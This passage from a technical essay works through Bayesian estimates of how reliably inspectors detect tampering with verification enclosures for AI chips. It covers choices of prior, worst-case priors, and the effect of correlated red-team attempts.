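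Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of recorded history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds were incomparably greater for someone who understood why it rises, because the rule uses only the count. He also noted that if someone changes the coin before every toss, past tosses don't help predict the next one. The 86% likewise applies only to the same device and the same kind of attempt.

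Forecasting several attempts takes more than the mean. The analyst averages the binomial formula over the posterior, which gives the beta-binomial distribution. If the posterior is Beta(a, b), then

P(j catches in the next m attempts) = C(m, j) × B(a + j, b + m − j) / B(a, b)

Here B is the beta function, and for positive whole numbers B(x, y) = (x − 1)! (y − 1)! / (x + y − 1)!. The next table applies the formula to five further attempts after five catches in five attempts. The last column shows the results of mistakenly treating p as known to be 6/7.

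| Catches in the next five | Beta-binomial, from Beta(6, 1) | Binomial, with p fixed at 6/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 46% |
| 4 | 27% | 39% |
| 3 | 12% | 13% |
| 2 or fewer | 6% | 2% |

The beta-binomial puts more weight on both extremes than a binomial with p fixed at 6/7, because the device's true detection probability may be much higher or lower than the average estimate. A second perfect score is only slightly more likely than not, so a miss in the second exercise would not suggest that the device had deteriorated. The chance that the inspectors catch all m further attempts is 6/(m + 6), which is 38% for ten attempts and 23% for twenty. With p fixed at 6/7, the chances would be 21% and 5%.

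Uncertainty about p also makes repeated failures more likely. After five catches, the chance of a miss on the next attempt is one in seven. If that attempt gets through, the posterior becomes Beta(6, 2), and the chance of missing the following attempt rises to one in four. The chance of missing both is therefore 1/28, or 3.6%, compared with 2.0% if p were fixed at 6/7.

Engineers who assess software for nuclear protection systems make the same kind of forecast. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the probability that a program will handle its next m demands correctly, given its past successes and failures. The assessor states only how much probability the evidence justifies for each range of failure rates, without having to commit to one prior. The method then finds the lowest probability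 of success that any prior consistent with those statements could give.

### A device that is either sound or broken

A uniform prior treats p = 0.6 and p = 0.95 as equally plausible, but an engineer might disagree. Suppose that p = 0.95 if the factory connected the enclosure's sensing mesh properly and p = 0.30 if it didn't. Suppose also that these are the only two possibilities and that they are equally likely.

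Laplace worked a problem of this form. An urn holds two balls, each white or black, and two draws with replacement both give white. This result is certain if both balls are white and has probability 1/4 if only one is. Treating the two cases as equally likely beforehand, Laplace got a probability of 4/5 that both balls are white, 1/5 that only one is, and 9/10 that the next draw would also be white.

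The calculation for the enclosure is easiest in odds, which start at one to one. Every catch multiplies the odds on "sound" by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and every miss divides them by 0.70/0.05, which is 14. Five catches raise the odds to about 318 to one, a probability of 99.7%. Four catches and a miss leave them at about 7 to one, or 88%. Three catches and two misses reverse the conclusion, lowering the probability that the enclosure is sound to 14%.

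The choice of prior also affects the predicted chance of catching the next attempt. After five catches, it is 95%, compared with 86% under the uniform prior. After four catches and a miss, it is 87%, compared with 71%.

Five attempts settle this question because a sound enclosure and a broken one would produce such different records. A sound enclosure catches all five attempts 77% of the time and a broken one 0.24% of the time, so five catches favour the sound enclosure by 318 to one. Under the uniform prior, much of the remaining doubt is between neighbouring values, such as p = 0.9 and p = 0.99. Each catch multiplies the odds in favour of 0.99 by only 1.1, so five catches multiply them by 1.6. It would take 61 catches in a row to favour 0.99 over 0.9 by 318 to one.

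Under a uniform prior, five catches and no misses leave less than a 0.1% chance that p is below 0.3. A short exercise can therefore be a good check for gross failure, such as a disconnected mesh, as long as the attempts would expose it. The calculation doesn't account for flaws that matter only against methods the team didn't try.

The 99.7% depends heavily on the assumption that no mediocre enclosures exist. If we add a third possibility with p = 0.75, such as a mesh with gaps at the corners, and give all three equal prior probability, five catches make "sound" 76% likely, "mediocre" 23%, and "broken" 0.2%. After four catches and a miss, "mediocre" is most likely at 63%, and "sound" is at 32%, compared with 88% in the two-way comparison.

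## How the prior dominates a handful of trials

The choice of beta prior can change the conclusion drawn from five catches at least as much as adding a mediocre enclosure did.

### The prior's share of the estimate

If an analyst starts from Beta(a, b) and sees k catches in n attempts, the posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). This is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed rate, k/n:

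posterior mean = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × prior mean + n/(a + b + n) × observed rate

The sum a + b is the prior weight, the number of trials the prior counts for. A prior with a weight of 5 determines half of the estimate after five trials, but only 8% of it after 59.

Suppose four analysts read the same report of five catches in five attempts. A sceptic expects a new device to fail most of the time against a well-resourced state, and starts from Beta(1, 4), which counts as one catch and four misses. The second uses the uniform prior, and the third uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default that counts as half a catch and half a miss. An optimist who trusts the manufacturer starts from Beta(9, 1).

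| Prior | Prior weight | Mean before | Mean after 5 of 5 | 95% lower credible bound after 5 of 5 | P(p above 0.9) after 5 of 5 | P(p above 0.9) after 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, Beta(1, 4) | 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 34% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 61% | 47% | 11% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 69% | 71% | 20% |
| Optimist, Beta(9, 1) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 81% | 77% | 42% |

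The sceptic gives equal weight to a prior mean of 0.20 and an observed rate of 1, and gets a posterior mean of 0.60. The optimist gives the exercise only a third of the weight, but still gets 0.93 because the prior mean was already 0.90. The posterior means differ by about 0.33, and the probabilities that the device meets a 90% standard differ by a factor of more than 90.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both meant to express ignorance, and they differ by only half an imaginary catch and half an imaginary miss. Yet the chance that the device meets the standard is slightly below even under the uniform prior and 71% under the Jeffreys prior. The third analyst, who uses the Jeffreys prior, agrees with the optimist for a different reason: this prior has so little weight that a perfect record pulls the estimated detection rate almost all the way up. With a single miss, the third analyst's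 chance falls to 20% and the optimist's to 42%.

Each prior also implies a probability of five straight catches. Averaging p^5 over Beta(1, 4) gives 1 in 126, while Beta(9, 1) gives 9 in 14. An outsider who found the two priors equally credible beforehand would therefore favour the optimist's by 81 to one afterwards. The sceptic is still almost certain that p is below 0.9, because Beta(1, 4) put only 0.01% of its probability above that value, and the five catches raised this about 83-fold, to only 0.83%.

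### How many catches bring them together

After n catches and no misses, the sceptic's mean is 1 − 4/(n + 5) and the optimist's is 1 − 1/(n + 10). The gap between them is

4/(n + 5) − 1/(n + 10)

The gap between the two means is 0.33 after five catches, 0.22 after ten and 0.13 after twenty. It first falls below 0.05 after 57 catches, when the means are 0.94 and 0.99. If the inspectors catch only 90% of attempts, it takes about 65 attempts to bring the gap below 0.05.

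The optimist and the sceptic can have similar mean estimates of p and still disagree about whether it meets the standard. After 57 straight catches, the optimist is 99.9% sure that p exceeds 0.9, but the sceptic is only 87% sure. To be 95% sure, the optimist needs 20 catches in a row, an analyst with a uniform prior needs 28, and the sceptic needs 72. If an agreement requires both governments to be satisfied, the more sceptical one determines how many attempts the exercise needs, and five or ten will not be enough.

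### Why no default prior is neutral

Statisticians have proposed several priors meant to contain no information, so that the estimate depends only on the exercise's results. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that three of them are flat on different scales. The uniform prior is flat in p, the Jeffreys prior in the arcsine of 2p − 1, and the Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), in the logarithm of the odds, p/q.

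A prior that is flat on one scale is uneven on another, so two analysts can both claim to have assumed nothing and still start from different probabilities. Suppose an operator must open two enclosures, and the chance that the inspectors catch both attempts is p². An analyst who gives every value of p the same density puts a 50% probability on p² being below 0.25. An analyst who gives every value of p² the same density puts that probability at 25%.

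The choice of prior matters after a perfect record, whereas in many problems it hardly matters because the data overwhelm it. After five catches in five trials, the likelihood p^5 rises up to p = 1, so the exercise contains no evidence that the device ever misses, and only the prior keeps the posterior away from 1. Kerman (2011) makes this argument in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* and concludes that the posterior quantiles are then essentially arbitrary, unless the analyst regards the prior as informative to some degree. The next table shows what happens after five catches as a symmetric prior, Beta(a, a), loses weight.

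| a | 95% lower credible bound | P(p above 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 61% | 47% |
| 1/2 (Jeffreys) | 69% | 71% |
| 1/3 (Kerman) | 75% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

An analyst who chooses a small enough a can turn five catches into near certainty that the device is excellent. The prior in the last row, Beta(0.01, 0.01), has a weight of only 0.02 trials but is still highly informative. It puts nearly all of its probability next to 0 and 1, which amounts to a belief that the device either always works or never does. The first catch rules out "never", so one catch in one attempt would give a 98% probability that p exceeds 0.9.

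The Haldane prior is the limit of this sequence. It has a prior weight of zero, so the posterior mean equals the observed rate. However, after five catches, the record a good device is most likely to produce, the posterior density is proportional to p^4/(1 − p). This is still improper, as Beta(0, 1) was before its first catch, so the analyst has no bound to report. With four catches and a miss, the posterior is an ordinary Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 0.80.

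Kerman proposed Beta(1/3, 1/3) as a neutral default because its posterior median falls almost exactly on the observed rate. After four catches in five attempts, for instance, the true p is about equally likely to be above or below 80%. This requires at least one catch and one miss, because after a perfect record the observed rate is 100% and p cannot be higher.

Harold Jeffreys also suggested a prior, quite different from the one named after him, for cases in which a law might hold without exception. As *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes it, this prior puts a lump of probability on "always" and an equal lump on "never", and spreads the rest evenly between them. If each lump is a quarter, the probability of "always" after n straight successes approaches (n + 1)/(n + 3) in a very large population. After five catches, it would be 75%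 likely that the device never misses an attempt of this kind. Under the uniform prior, that probability is zero after any number of catches, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any single value. The paper says that the lumps agree with the intuition of experimental scientists but calls their construction ad hoc.

### A better default, or no default at all

Because of this sensitivity, some statisticians look for the default prior that behaves best when a record contains no failures, while others say that analysts should stop using default priors for such records.

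*A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) addresses the case of zero events. By Kerman's account, it criticises beta priors with either parameter below 1, using examples to show that such priors can influence the posterior far more than their small weight suggests. This objection applies to the Jeffreys prior as well as the more extreme ones, but not to the uniform prior, which the paper calls Bayes-Laplace. The uniform prior also gives the most cautious bound of any symmetric prior with a ≤ 1, as the table shows for five catches.

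In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three statisticians added that, among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. They also corrected a popular misuse of the rule, in which someone who has seen no misses in n trials promises at most three in the next n. The rule bounds the average number of misses, and the actual number varies around that average. Under a uniform prior and with large n, the chance of no misses in the second run is 1/2, the chance of exactly one is 1/4, and the chance keeps halving with each additional miss. The probability of three or fewer misses is therefore 15/16, or 93.75%, so they suggested a "Rule of Four" instead. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017), Tuyl again defended the uniform prior, this time for trials with more than two possible outcomes, after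 finding a rival default inadequate when some outcomes have not occurred.

Geisser offered a related argument for the uniform prior in *On Prior Distributions for Binary Trials* (1984). He argued that because p is never observed, an impartial analyst should start with the observable counts and derive the prior for p from them. The uniform prior gives each count from zero to five catches a probability of one in six. The Jeffreys prior puts 49% of the probability on the two extreme counts, zero and five, and the Haldane prior in effect puts all of it there. The uniform prior is easier to defend for a red team that doesn't know what to expect.

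Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject the search for a default prior. They argue that choosing one respected default does not make an analysis objective if other respected defaults give very different answers. They also point out that every symmetric prior puts half of its probability above 0.5, which is absurd for many rare events. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, when the old agent caused about 15 in 10,000. No radiologist would have considered a risk above 50% plausible beforehand. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one.

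They instead used a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior, which has a mean equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and gives a 95% probability that the new risk is below five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%. When they kept the prior mean and varied the prior weight from 1 to 5,000, the upper bound never exceeded 0.4%.

Their second argument is that a conservative estimate can lead to a risky decision. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. Using the conservative rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gives a probability of under 2% that Casey was ill, which would have led the doctors to underestimate the danger. The informative prior, Beta(1, 999),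 gives 5.3%.

The same reversal can happen in verification. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has opened an enclosure, and the inspectors then report nothing. The chance of an undetected opening is 4.8% if p is at the exact bound of 55%, and 1.6% if p is at the uniform-prior mean of 86%. A low p is cautious when governments decide whether to rely on the device, but it also makes an honest rival seem about three times as likely to have opened an enclosure, which could lead a government to abandon a working agreement.

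Kerman's results show a weakness in how Winkler and colleagues built their prior. He applied a similar method to a trial with two adverse events among 1,400 patients and found two beta distributions with the required mean and 95th percentile. One had a prior weight of about 29 and the other about 157. When he moved the 95th percentile to twice the mean, the two solutions had weights of about 13 and 2,488. An expert's mean and single percentile may therefore fit two priors that represent very different amounts of knowledge.

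The contrast-agent prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), also has a parameter close to zero, which Tuyl and colleagues warned about. It puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. This would surprise a radiologist who had said the new agent was "probably like the old agent, and almost certainly not five times worse."

The case against the uniform prior is weaker for a red team than in medicine. A miss probability above 50% is not absurd for a new enclosure facing specialists from a national laboratory, so a prior that gives it substantial weight is reasonable. But Winkler and colleagues are right that the default priors disagree most when there are few trials. By their calculation, the 95% upper limit after 167 trials with no events ranges from zero under a Beta(0, 0) prior to 1.8% under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The top of that range rises to 24% with ten trials and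 39% with five. An analyst who has to use a default can justify the uniform prior as the most cautious of the usual ones, provided they state in the report that it is a choice.

### Where an informative prior could come from

A team that wants to do better needs evidence from outside the exercise. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, list the evidence that software assessors use, including formal analysis of the code, the record of similar systems, and improvements in how developers work. For verification hardware, the nearest equivalents are component tests, the record of similar devices, and design review.

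Component tests are easy to repeat, so they can provide many trials. Suppose a factory drills into 200 samples of an enclosure's sensing mesh and the mesh registers 198 of the holes. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean for the mesh is 98.5%. But detecting an attack also requires an inspector to read the log correctly. In a rehearsal, inspectors did so in eight of ten cases, which gives a posterior mean of 75%. If the two steps fail independently, the estimate for the whole chain is 0.985 × 0.75, or 74%. The 200 drillings do little to narrow this estimate because most of the uncertainty comes from the inspection step, which has only ten trials. They also don't measure how well the system detects an attack that avoids the mesh.

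Design review produces a judgment instead of a count. Salako and Zhao describe an assessor who is 90% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in a thousand, partly because its developers had to meet a strict level of an international safety standard. That confidence is reasonable if earlier systems built to the standard proved reliable. Verification enclosures for AI chips have almost no such history, so reviewers would have to rely on their own opinions of the drawings.

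An analyst can base a prior on recorded catches and misses for similar devices, such as ordinary tamper-indicating seals, but the borrowed data can outweigh the new trials. Suppose inspectors caught 18 of 20 attempts on an earlier enclosure, and an analyst adds that record to a uniform prior to get Beta(19, 3). The manufacturer then changes the hinge, and the inspectors catch only one of five attempts on the new model. The posterior is Beta(20, 7), with a mean of 74%. An analyst who used the uniform prior without the old record would estimate 29%.

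Kerman advises analysts always to count earlier data as fewer trials than they were. If the 20 old attempts count as five, the prior becomes Beta(5.5, 1.5) and the estimate after the poor exercise falls to 54%. That is better, but analysts have to choose the discount in advance, when nobody knows how much the new hinge matters.

A mixture prior adjusts the weight of the old record according to how well it fits the new trials. Suppose the analyst gives a 50% probability to the old record being relevant, which implies a Beta(19, 3) prior, and 50% to it being irrelevant, which implies a uniform prior. One catch in five is 38 times as likely under the uniform prior as under Beta(19, 3), so the old record has almost no effect on the estimate, which is 30%. If the inspectors catch all five, the probability that the old record is relevant rises to 75%, and the estimate is 88%. A post on a statistics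 blog, *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, reports a theorem on how the mixture weights reduce conflict between a prior and new data, and discusses their use in clinical trials.

A mixture prior can't correct a bias that the new exercise doesn't reveal. If equally unskilled attackers test the old and new enclosures, the two records will agree and the prior will look well supported. Manufacturers may also publish results only for their best products. Software assessors can often borrow an old system's record because the new system faces similar demands, but an adversary who has read about the old enclosure will attack the new one differently.

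### Choosing a prior with something at stake

Even honest analysts tend to be overconfident. Guidance on Bayesian analysis from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reports that analysts often underestimate their uncertainty and choose unrealistically informative priors. It mentions the common habit of giving zero probability to values outside some range. No evidence can then raise the probability of those values, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times anything is zero. A government that gave zero probability to p above 0.9 would still do so after a thousand catches in a row.

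Governments also have reasons to skew their priors, depending on what they want from the agreement. A state that fears being cheated has reason to choose a pessimistic prior such as Beta(1, 4) and to ask for human inspections as well. A state that wants to keep inspectors out of its data centres has reason to argue that the hardware is enough on its own, and so does a state that plans to cheat and thinks it knows how to defeat the device. Each could cite real evidence, since the sceptic can point to how few of these devices anyone has attacked and the optimist can point to the component tests.

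Fixing the priors before the exercise at least stops either side from adjusting them to fit the result. The analyst can then report the posterior under each side's prior. With five catches, the two posteriors for the same claim would be 0.8% and 77%. Reporting both is honest but doesn't help anyone decide.

### The worst prior consistent with the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad use for nuclear protection software, doesn't require a complete prior. An assessor might state only that there is "a 90% chance that the failure probability is below one in a thousand", and then report the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with that statement could give.

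Suppose a design review persuades two governments that there is a 50% chance an enclosure's p is at least 0.9, and they agree on nothing else. The inspectors then catch five attempts out of five. What is the lowest probability that they will also catch the next five, across all priors consistent with the agreed statement?

For the half of the probability at 0.9 or above, the worst case is that all of it sits at exactly 0.9. A device with that p catches five attempts in a row with probability A = 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The other half can sit anywhere below 0.9. If it all sits at a single value, let w be the probability that a device with that value catches five in a row. The forecast for the next five is then

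P(next five caught) = (A² + w²)/(A + w)

The numerator is proportional to the chance of ten straight catches, and the denominator to the chance of the five already observed.

| Where the other half of the probability sits | P(next five caught) |
|---|---|
| p = 0 | 59% |
| p = 0.50 | 56% |
| p = 0.755 | 49% |
| p = 0.85 | 53% |
| just below 0.90 | 59% |

The forecast is lowered most by the possibility of a mediocre device, which could easily have passed the first exercise and could easily fail the second. A worthless device does not lower the forecast, because the five catches have already ruled it out, and a device just below 0.9 lowers it only a little, because it is nearly as good as the agreed standard. The forecast is lowest where the derivative of the formula is zero, at w = (√2 − 1) × A. This corresponds to p = 0.755 and a forecast of 2w, or 49%. Spreading the probability over several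 values cannot lower the forecast further.

The result is above the 30% that the same method gives before the exercise, and not far below the 55% from a uniform prior. After a longer exercise, the method can be much more pessimistic than the uniform prior. After 100 catches in a row, the uniform prior gives a 95% chance that the inspectors will catch the next five, while the worst case has risen only to 58%. It can never exceed 59%, because the governments have not agreed on any evidence for values above 0.9, so the worst case always includes the possibility that the good devices are no better than 0.9.

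The exercise can fail to provide any support for a claim about p itself. If the claim is that p is at least 0.9, the worst prior puts half of the probability at 0.9 and half just below it. Any number of catches is almost equally likely under both, so the probability of the claim stays at 50%. The exercise can support a claim whose threshold is lower than the one in the agreed statement. If the claim is that p is at least 0.8, the worst prior puts the lower half just below 0.8, and each catch multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.9/0.8. Five catches raise its probability from 50% to 64%, and 25 raise it to 95%.

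If the governments also accept a 20% chance that p is at least 0.99, as part of the original 50%, the worst-case forecast for the next five attempts rises considerably. After five catches, it rises from 49% to 64%, and after 100, from 58% to 93%. A review that could justify this extra statement would therefore raise the forecast more than adding 95 catches to the original five.

Salako and Muhammad's general solution, published in 2025, allows for failures and any number of agreed ranges. As in the example, the worst prior always puts all of each range's probability on a single point, and their equations locate those points. The worst-case figure rises with every success and falls with every failure. As the assessor divides the scale into ever finer ranges, the figure approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, so the pessimism comes entirely from the parts of the prior that the assessor has not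 specified.

They stress that the worst-case prior depends on what is being asked, so an analyst cannot use the same one for every question. In the example, the worst-case prior puts the lower half of its probability at p = 0.755 for forecasting five attempts, at 0.713 for forecasting one, and just below 0.9 for judging whether the device meets the 90% standard. They also distinguish the method from robust Bayesian analysis, which reports the best case as well. The best case here is a perfect device, so a robust analysis of five catches would put the chance of catching the next five between 49% and 100%.

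This approach appeals to governments that distrust each other because they need to negotiate only a few probabilities instead of a whole curve. The forecast still depends on those probabilities, though. After the same five catches, the worst-case forecast for the next five attempts is 28% if the sceptical government accepts only a 10% chance that p is at least 0.9, and 57% if the optimistic one persuades it to accept a 90% chance.

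## When attempts are not independent

The worst-case forecasts, like all the earlier bounds, depend on five catches being five separate pieces of evidence. If the same chance event decided all five, together they provide little more evidence than a single catch.

### How attempts come to share a fate

Suppose a red team makes twenty attempts to open tamper-evident enclosures of one design, in four groups of five. Each group has its own enclosure, specialist and tool, and the team reseals the enclosure between attempts. The inspectors catch all twenty.

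Attempts within a group share conditions that can affect detection. The factory may have bonded that enclosure's mesh unusually well, or the specialist may leave the same burr around every hole. If one inspector examined all five on the same afternoon, finding the first hole may have shown them where to look for the rest. Each of these conditions makes a second detection more likely after a first, without making the design any better against a different specialist.

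Software engineers have studied the same problem. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) review several reasons a program's failures cluster. The inputs that cause failure often lie close together, so a program that receives one may soon receive others. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. Similarly, an intruder who has defeated a sensor once has learned how to do it again.

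The 14% bound, which assumes independent attempts, still holds for the average miss probability across the four groups the team tried, provided that attempts within each group are independent once that group's own p is fixed. But the governments must apply the figure to other enclosures and other specialists, because a real evader will use none of these four groups. For that purpose, the exercise is a sample of only four groups, so the 14% bound is not justified.

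### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

If each catch is scored as 1 and each miss as 0, the intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two attempts in the same group. At ρ = 0, the result of one attempt gives no information about the other, and at ρ = 1, all attempts in a group end the same way. After one miss, the chance that another attempt in the group is also missed is q + ρ × p, where p is the probability of catching an attempt and q = 1 − p. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, that chance is 55%, compared with 10% if the attempts were independent.

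A single score has variance p × q. The variance of a group's total is the sum of its m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances between different attempts, each equal to ρ × p × q:

variance of the group's total = m × p × q × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. If the groups are independent of each other, the same factor applies to the whole exercise. Dividing by it gives the effective number of trials, the number of independent attempts that would estimate p equally precisely:

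effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Medical researchers use the same factor when they assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment instead of individuals. *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021) explains that they must multiply the number of participants a trial of individuals would need by exactly this factor.

The table applies it to the twenty catches and puts the effective number into the zero-miss bound.

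| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of trials | q at most | p at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 17.2 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 19% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.7 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 53% | 47% |

The effective number need not be whole. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05, 6.67, 1) returns the 64%.

At ρ = 1, the twenty attempts count as four independent attempts. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the medical equivalent, in which there is no advantage in measuring more than one patient in a practice if all its patients are identical. At ρ = 0.5, twenty further attempts in the same four groups would raise the effective number only from 6.7 to 7.3, while twenty attempts in four new groups would double it to 13.3. The effective number cannot exceed the number of groups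 divided by ρ, however many attempts the team makes in each group. For four groups at ρ = 0.5, that limit is eight.

### A perfect record hides the correlation

Analysts normally estimate ρ by comparing the variation between groups with the total variation. When the inspectors catch everything, both are zero and the ratio is undefined. The record is then consistent with either an excellent design and independent attempts or a mediocre design and attempts that succeed or fail together. A design with p = 0.8 would catch all twenty attempts 1% of the time if they were independent, and 41% of the time if all attempts in a group had the same outcome.

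In *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) simulated surveys that sample people in clusters, and excluded every simulated sample whose estimated variance was zero. A red team cannot do that, because a perfect record has zero estimated variance and is the result a good device is most likely to produce.

Misses would provide some information. If the inspectors had missed five attempts, all in the same group, independence would be hard to defend, because five randomly scattered misses would all land in one group only once in 3,876 exercises on average. But with only four groups, we still could not tell whether ρ was 0.4 or 0.9. Chatfield and Farewell warn that estimates of the correlation are imprecise whenever there are few clusters, even in large trials.

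The analyst therefore has to assume a correlation or take one from elsewhere. Medical researchers often do the latter. For example, *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* estimated correlations from national clinical data on newborns. Medical values tend to be low. Chatfield and Farewell call 0.04 fairly typical, but even that can mean large differences between clusters. If the average rate is 50%, the middle 95% of clusters have rates between 31% and 69%. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a plausible correlation is no larger than the smallest of the overall rate, one minus that rate, and one third.

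For a device that misses one attempt in ten, the rule would cap ρ at about 0.1, and the bound on q would be a reassuring 19%. However, the rule assumes that rates are spread fairly smoothly across clusters. Chatfield and Farewell accept that correlations near 1 may arise when clusters receive such different care that their rates fall into two separate groups. Detection rates could easily split this way across evasion methods. For example, a sensor tuned to metal probes might detect all of them and miss every glass one.

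Borrowed values can also be badly wrong. Chatfield and Farewell describe a hospital-cleaning trial whose planners assumed a correlation of 0.3, but the data later gave 0.0001. On the log-odds scale, the same data gave 0.1, and some statistical software reports only the log-odds value by default. Earlier red-team exercises would be a more relevant source than hospitals, but they are probably too small to give reliable estimates. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level*, which collected correlations from ten years of medical trials, excluded feasibility studies because their estimates may be unreliable.

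Without a good source for ρ, the cautious choice is ρ = 1, which bounds q at 53%. Even this assumes that the groups are independent. If the same inspector examined all twenty enclosures and was exceptionally good, the exercise could be close to a single trial, and one catch in one trial bounds q at 95%.

### Why the effective number is approximate

The design effect describes the variance of the catch rate, but the zero-miss bound depends on the probability of a perfect record. Two designs can have the same average p and the same ρ but different chances of a perfect record, depending on how p varies between groups.

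The beta-binomial distribution is a common model of that variation. Each group draws its own p from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and its attempts are then independent with that p. The average detection probability is a/(a + b), and the correlation is

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

The formula for the number of catches is the same one used to forecast the next five attempts after five catches, but the beta distribution has a different meaning. In the forecast, it described an analyst's uncertainty about a single fixed p, which more trials would have reduced. Here it describes real differences between groups, which remain however many trials the team runs. With an average p of 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the distribution is Beta(0.9, 0.1), so about 62% of groups have a p above 0.99 and about 8% have a p below 0.5.

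With ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial model bounds q at 29% after the twenty catches, while the effective number of trials gives 36%. Other patterns of variation with the same correlation give bounds from 23% to 36%. The highest comes from a design that catches every attempt in 47% of groups and each attempt in the rest with probability 32%. Its average p is 64%, yet it would produce twenty catches in a row in 5% of exercises. The bound from the effective number of trials is therefore close to the highest that a correlation of 0.5 allows in this case.

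Having few groups causes more trouble when the analyst estimates the correlation from the data. Franco and colleagues found that when they used the simplest method to estimate the variance from clustered samples, all the intervals they tested contained the true value less often than the stated confidence level. They attribute this mainly to uncertainty about the effective sample size. One published correction reduces that size further when there are few clusters. Its one-sided form would cut an effective sample size of 6.7 trials to 3.6, which is fewer than the four groups themselves. The correction makes little sense when the correlation is assumed rather than estimated, and even the smallest of the simulated surveys had about ten clusters.

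### What a hierarchical model adds

A hierarchical model treats the correlation as another unknown. Each group has its own p, and a second distribution describes how p varies between groups. The analyst puts priors on the average and spread of that distribution, then uses the results to update the average, the spread and each group's p together.

The model averages over the plausible correlations, so the bound no longer depends on assuming a single one. It also uses the results from every group to estimate p for each one. If the inspectors caught three of five attempts in one group and all the attempts in the others, the model would put p for the first group somewhere between 60% and the overall rate. The model can forecast the result for a new group too, which is the case that matters to a government expecting an unfamiliar attacker.

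But the prior has a strong influence. In the simplest version, the attempts within each group are either fully independent or fully dependent, meaning all are caught or all are missed. If the average p has a uniform prior, the probability of twenty catches is 1/21 under independence and 1/5 under full dependence, so the perfect record multiplies the odds of full dependence by 4.2.

| Prior probability of shared fates | After twenty catches | 95% lower credible bound on average p |
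|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 4% | 85% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 50% | 81% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% | 55% |

Two analysts who start with probabilities of 1% and 50% end up with bounds 28 points apart, and the exercise cannot settle their disagreement. More attempts per group would not help much, because even if the team made a thousand in each group and learned each group's p almost exactly, it would have only four values from which to judge how p varies. Four values close to 1 could come from a design that is good against everyone, or from one that fails against one specialist in five. The second design would still do well in all four groups 41% of the time, or 51% of the time if the exercise had only three groups.

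### The 2022 result on dependent tests

In their paper on whether software assessors need to assume independent tests, Salako and Zhao prove how much a small doubt about independence can matter. They model a series of tests as a chain in which each result depends on the one before. Let x be the probability of failure on any one test, and λ the probability that another failure follows a failure. If λ = x, the tests are independent, and if λ is larger, successes and failures both come in runs. The probability of n successes in a row is

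(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ) × x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1)

At λ = 1, the term in square brackets equals 1, so the program passes all the tests with probability 1 − x, however many there are.

The theorem applies when an assessor has seen no failures and wants to know whether x is below some target, where the target is less than one half. The assessor must have a complete, continuous prior for x and must state how likely positive and negative dependence are. The prior probability that x meets the target must be at least the probability of negative dependence and at most one minus the probability of positive dependence. The theorem gives the lowest confidence that x meets the target that any prior satisfying these conditions could produce.

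As successes accumulate, this worst-case confidence rises to certainty if the assessor rules out positive dependence, but eventually falls to zero if the assessor gives positive dependence any probability at all. Allowing for negative dependence, where successes and failures tend to alternate, has almost no effect, because a long run of successes is evidence against it.

The next table applies the theorem to an enclosure. It counts a miss as the failure and uses a uniform prior and a target of p ≥ 0.9. The last column allows for a 5% chance of positive dependence and no chance of negative dependence.

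| Catches in a row | Confidence if independent | Worst case with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 20 | 89% | 48% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 31% |
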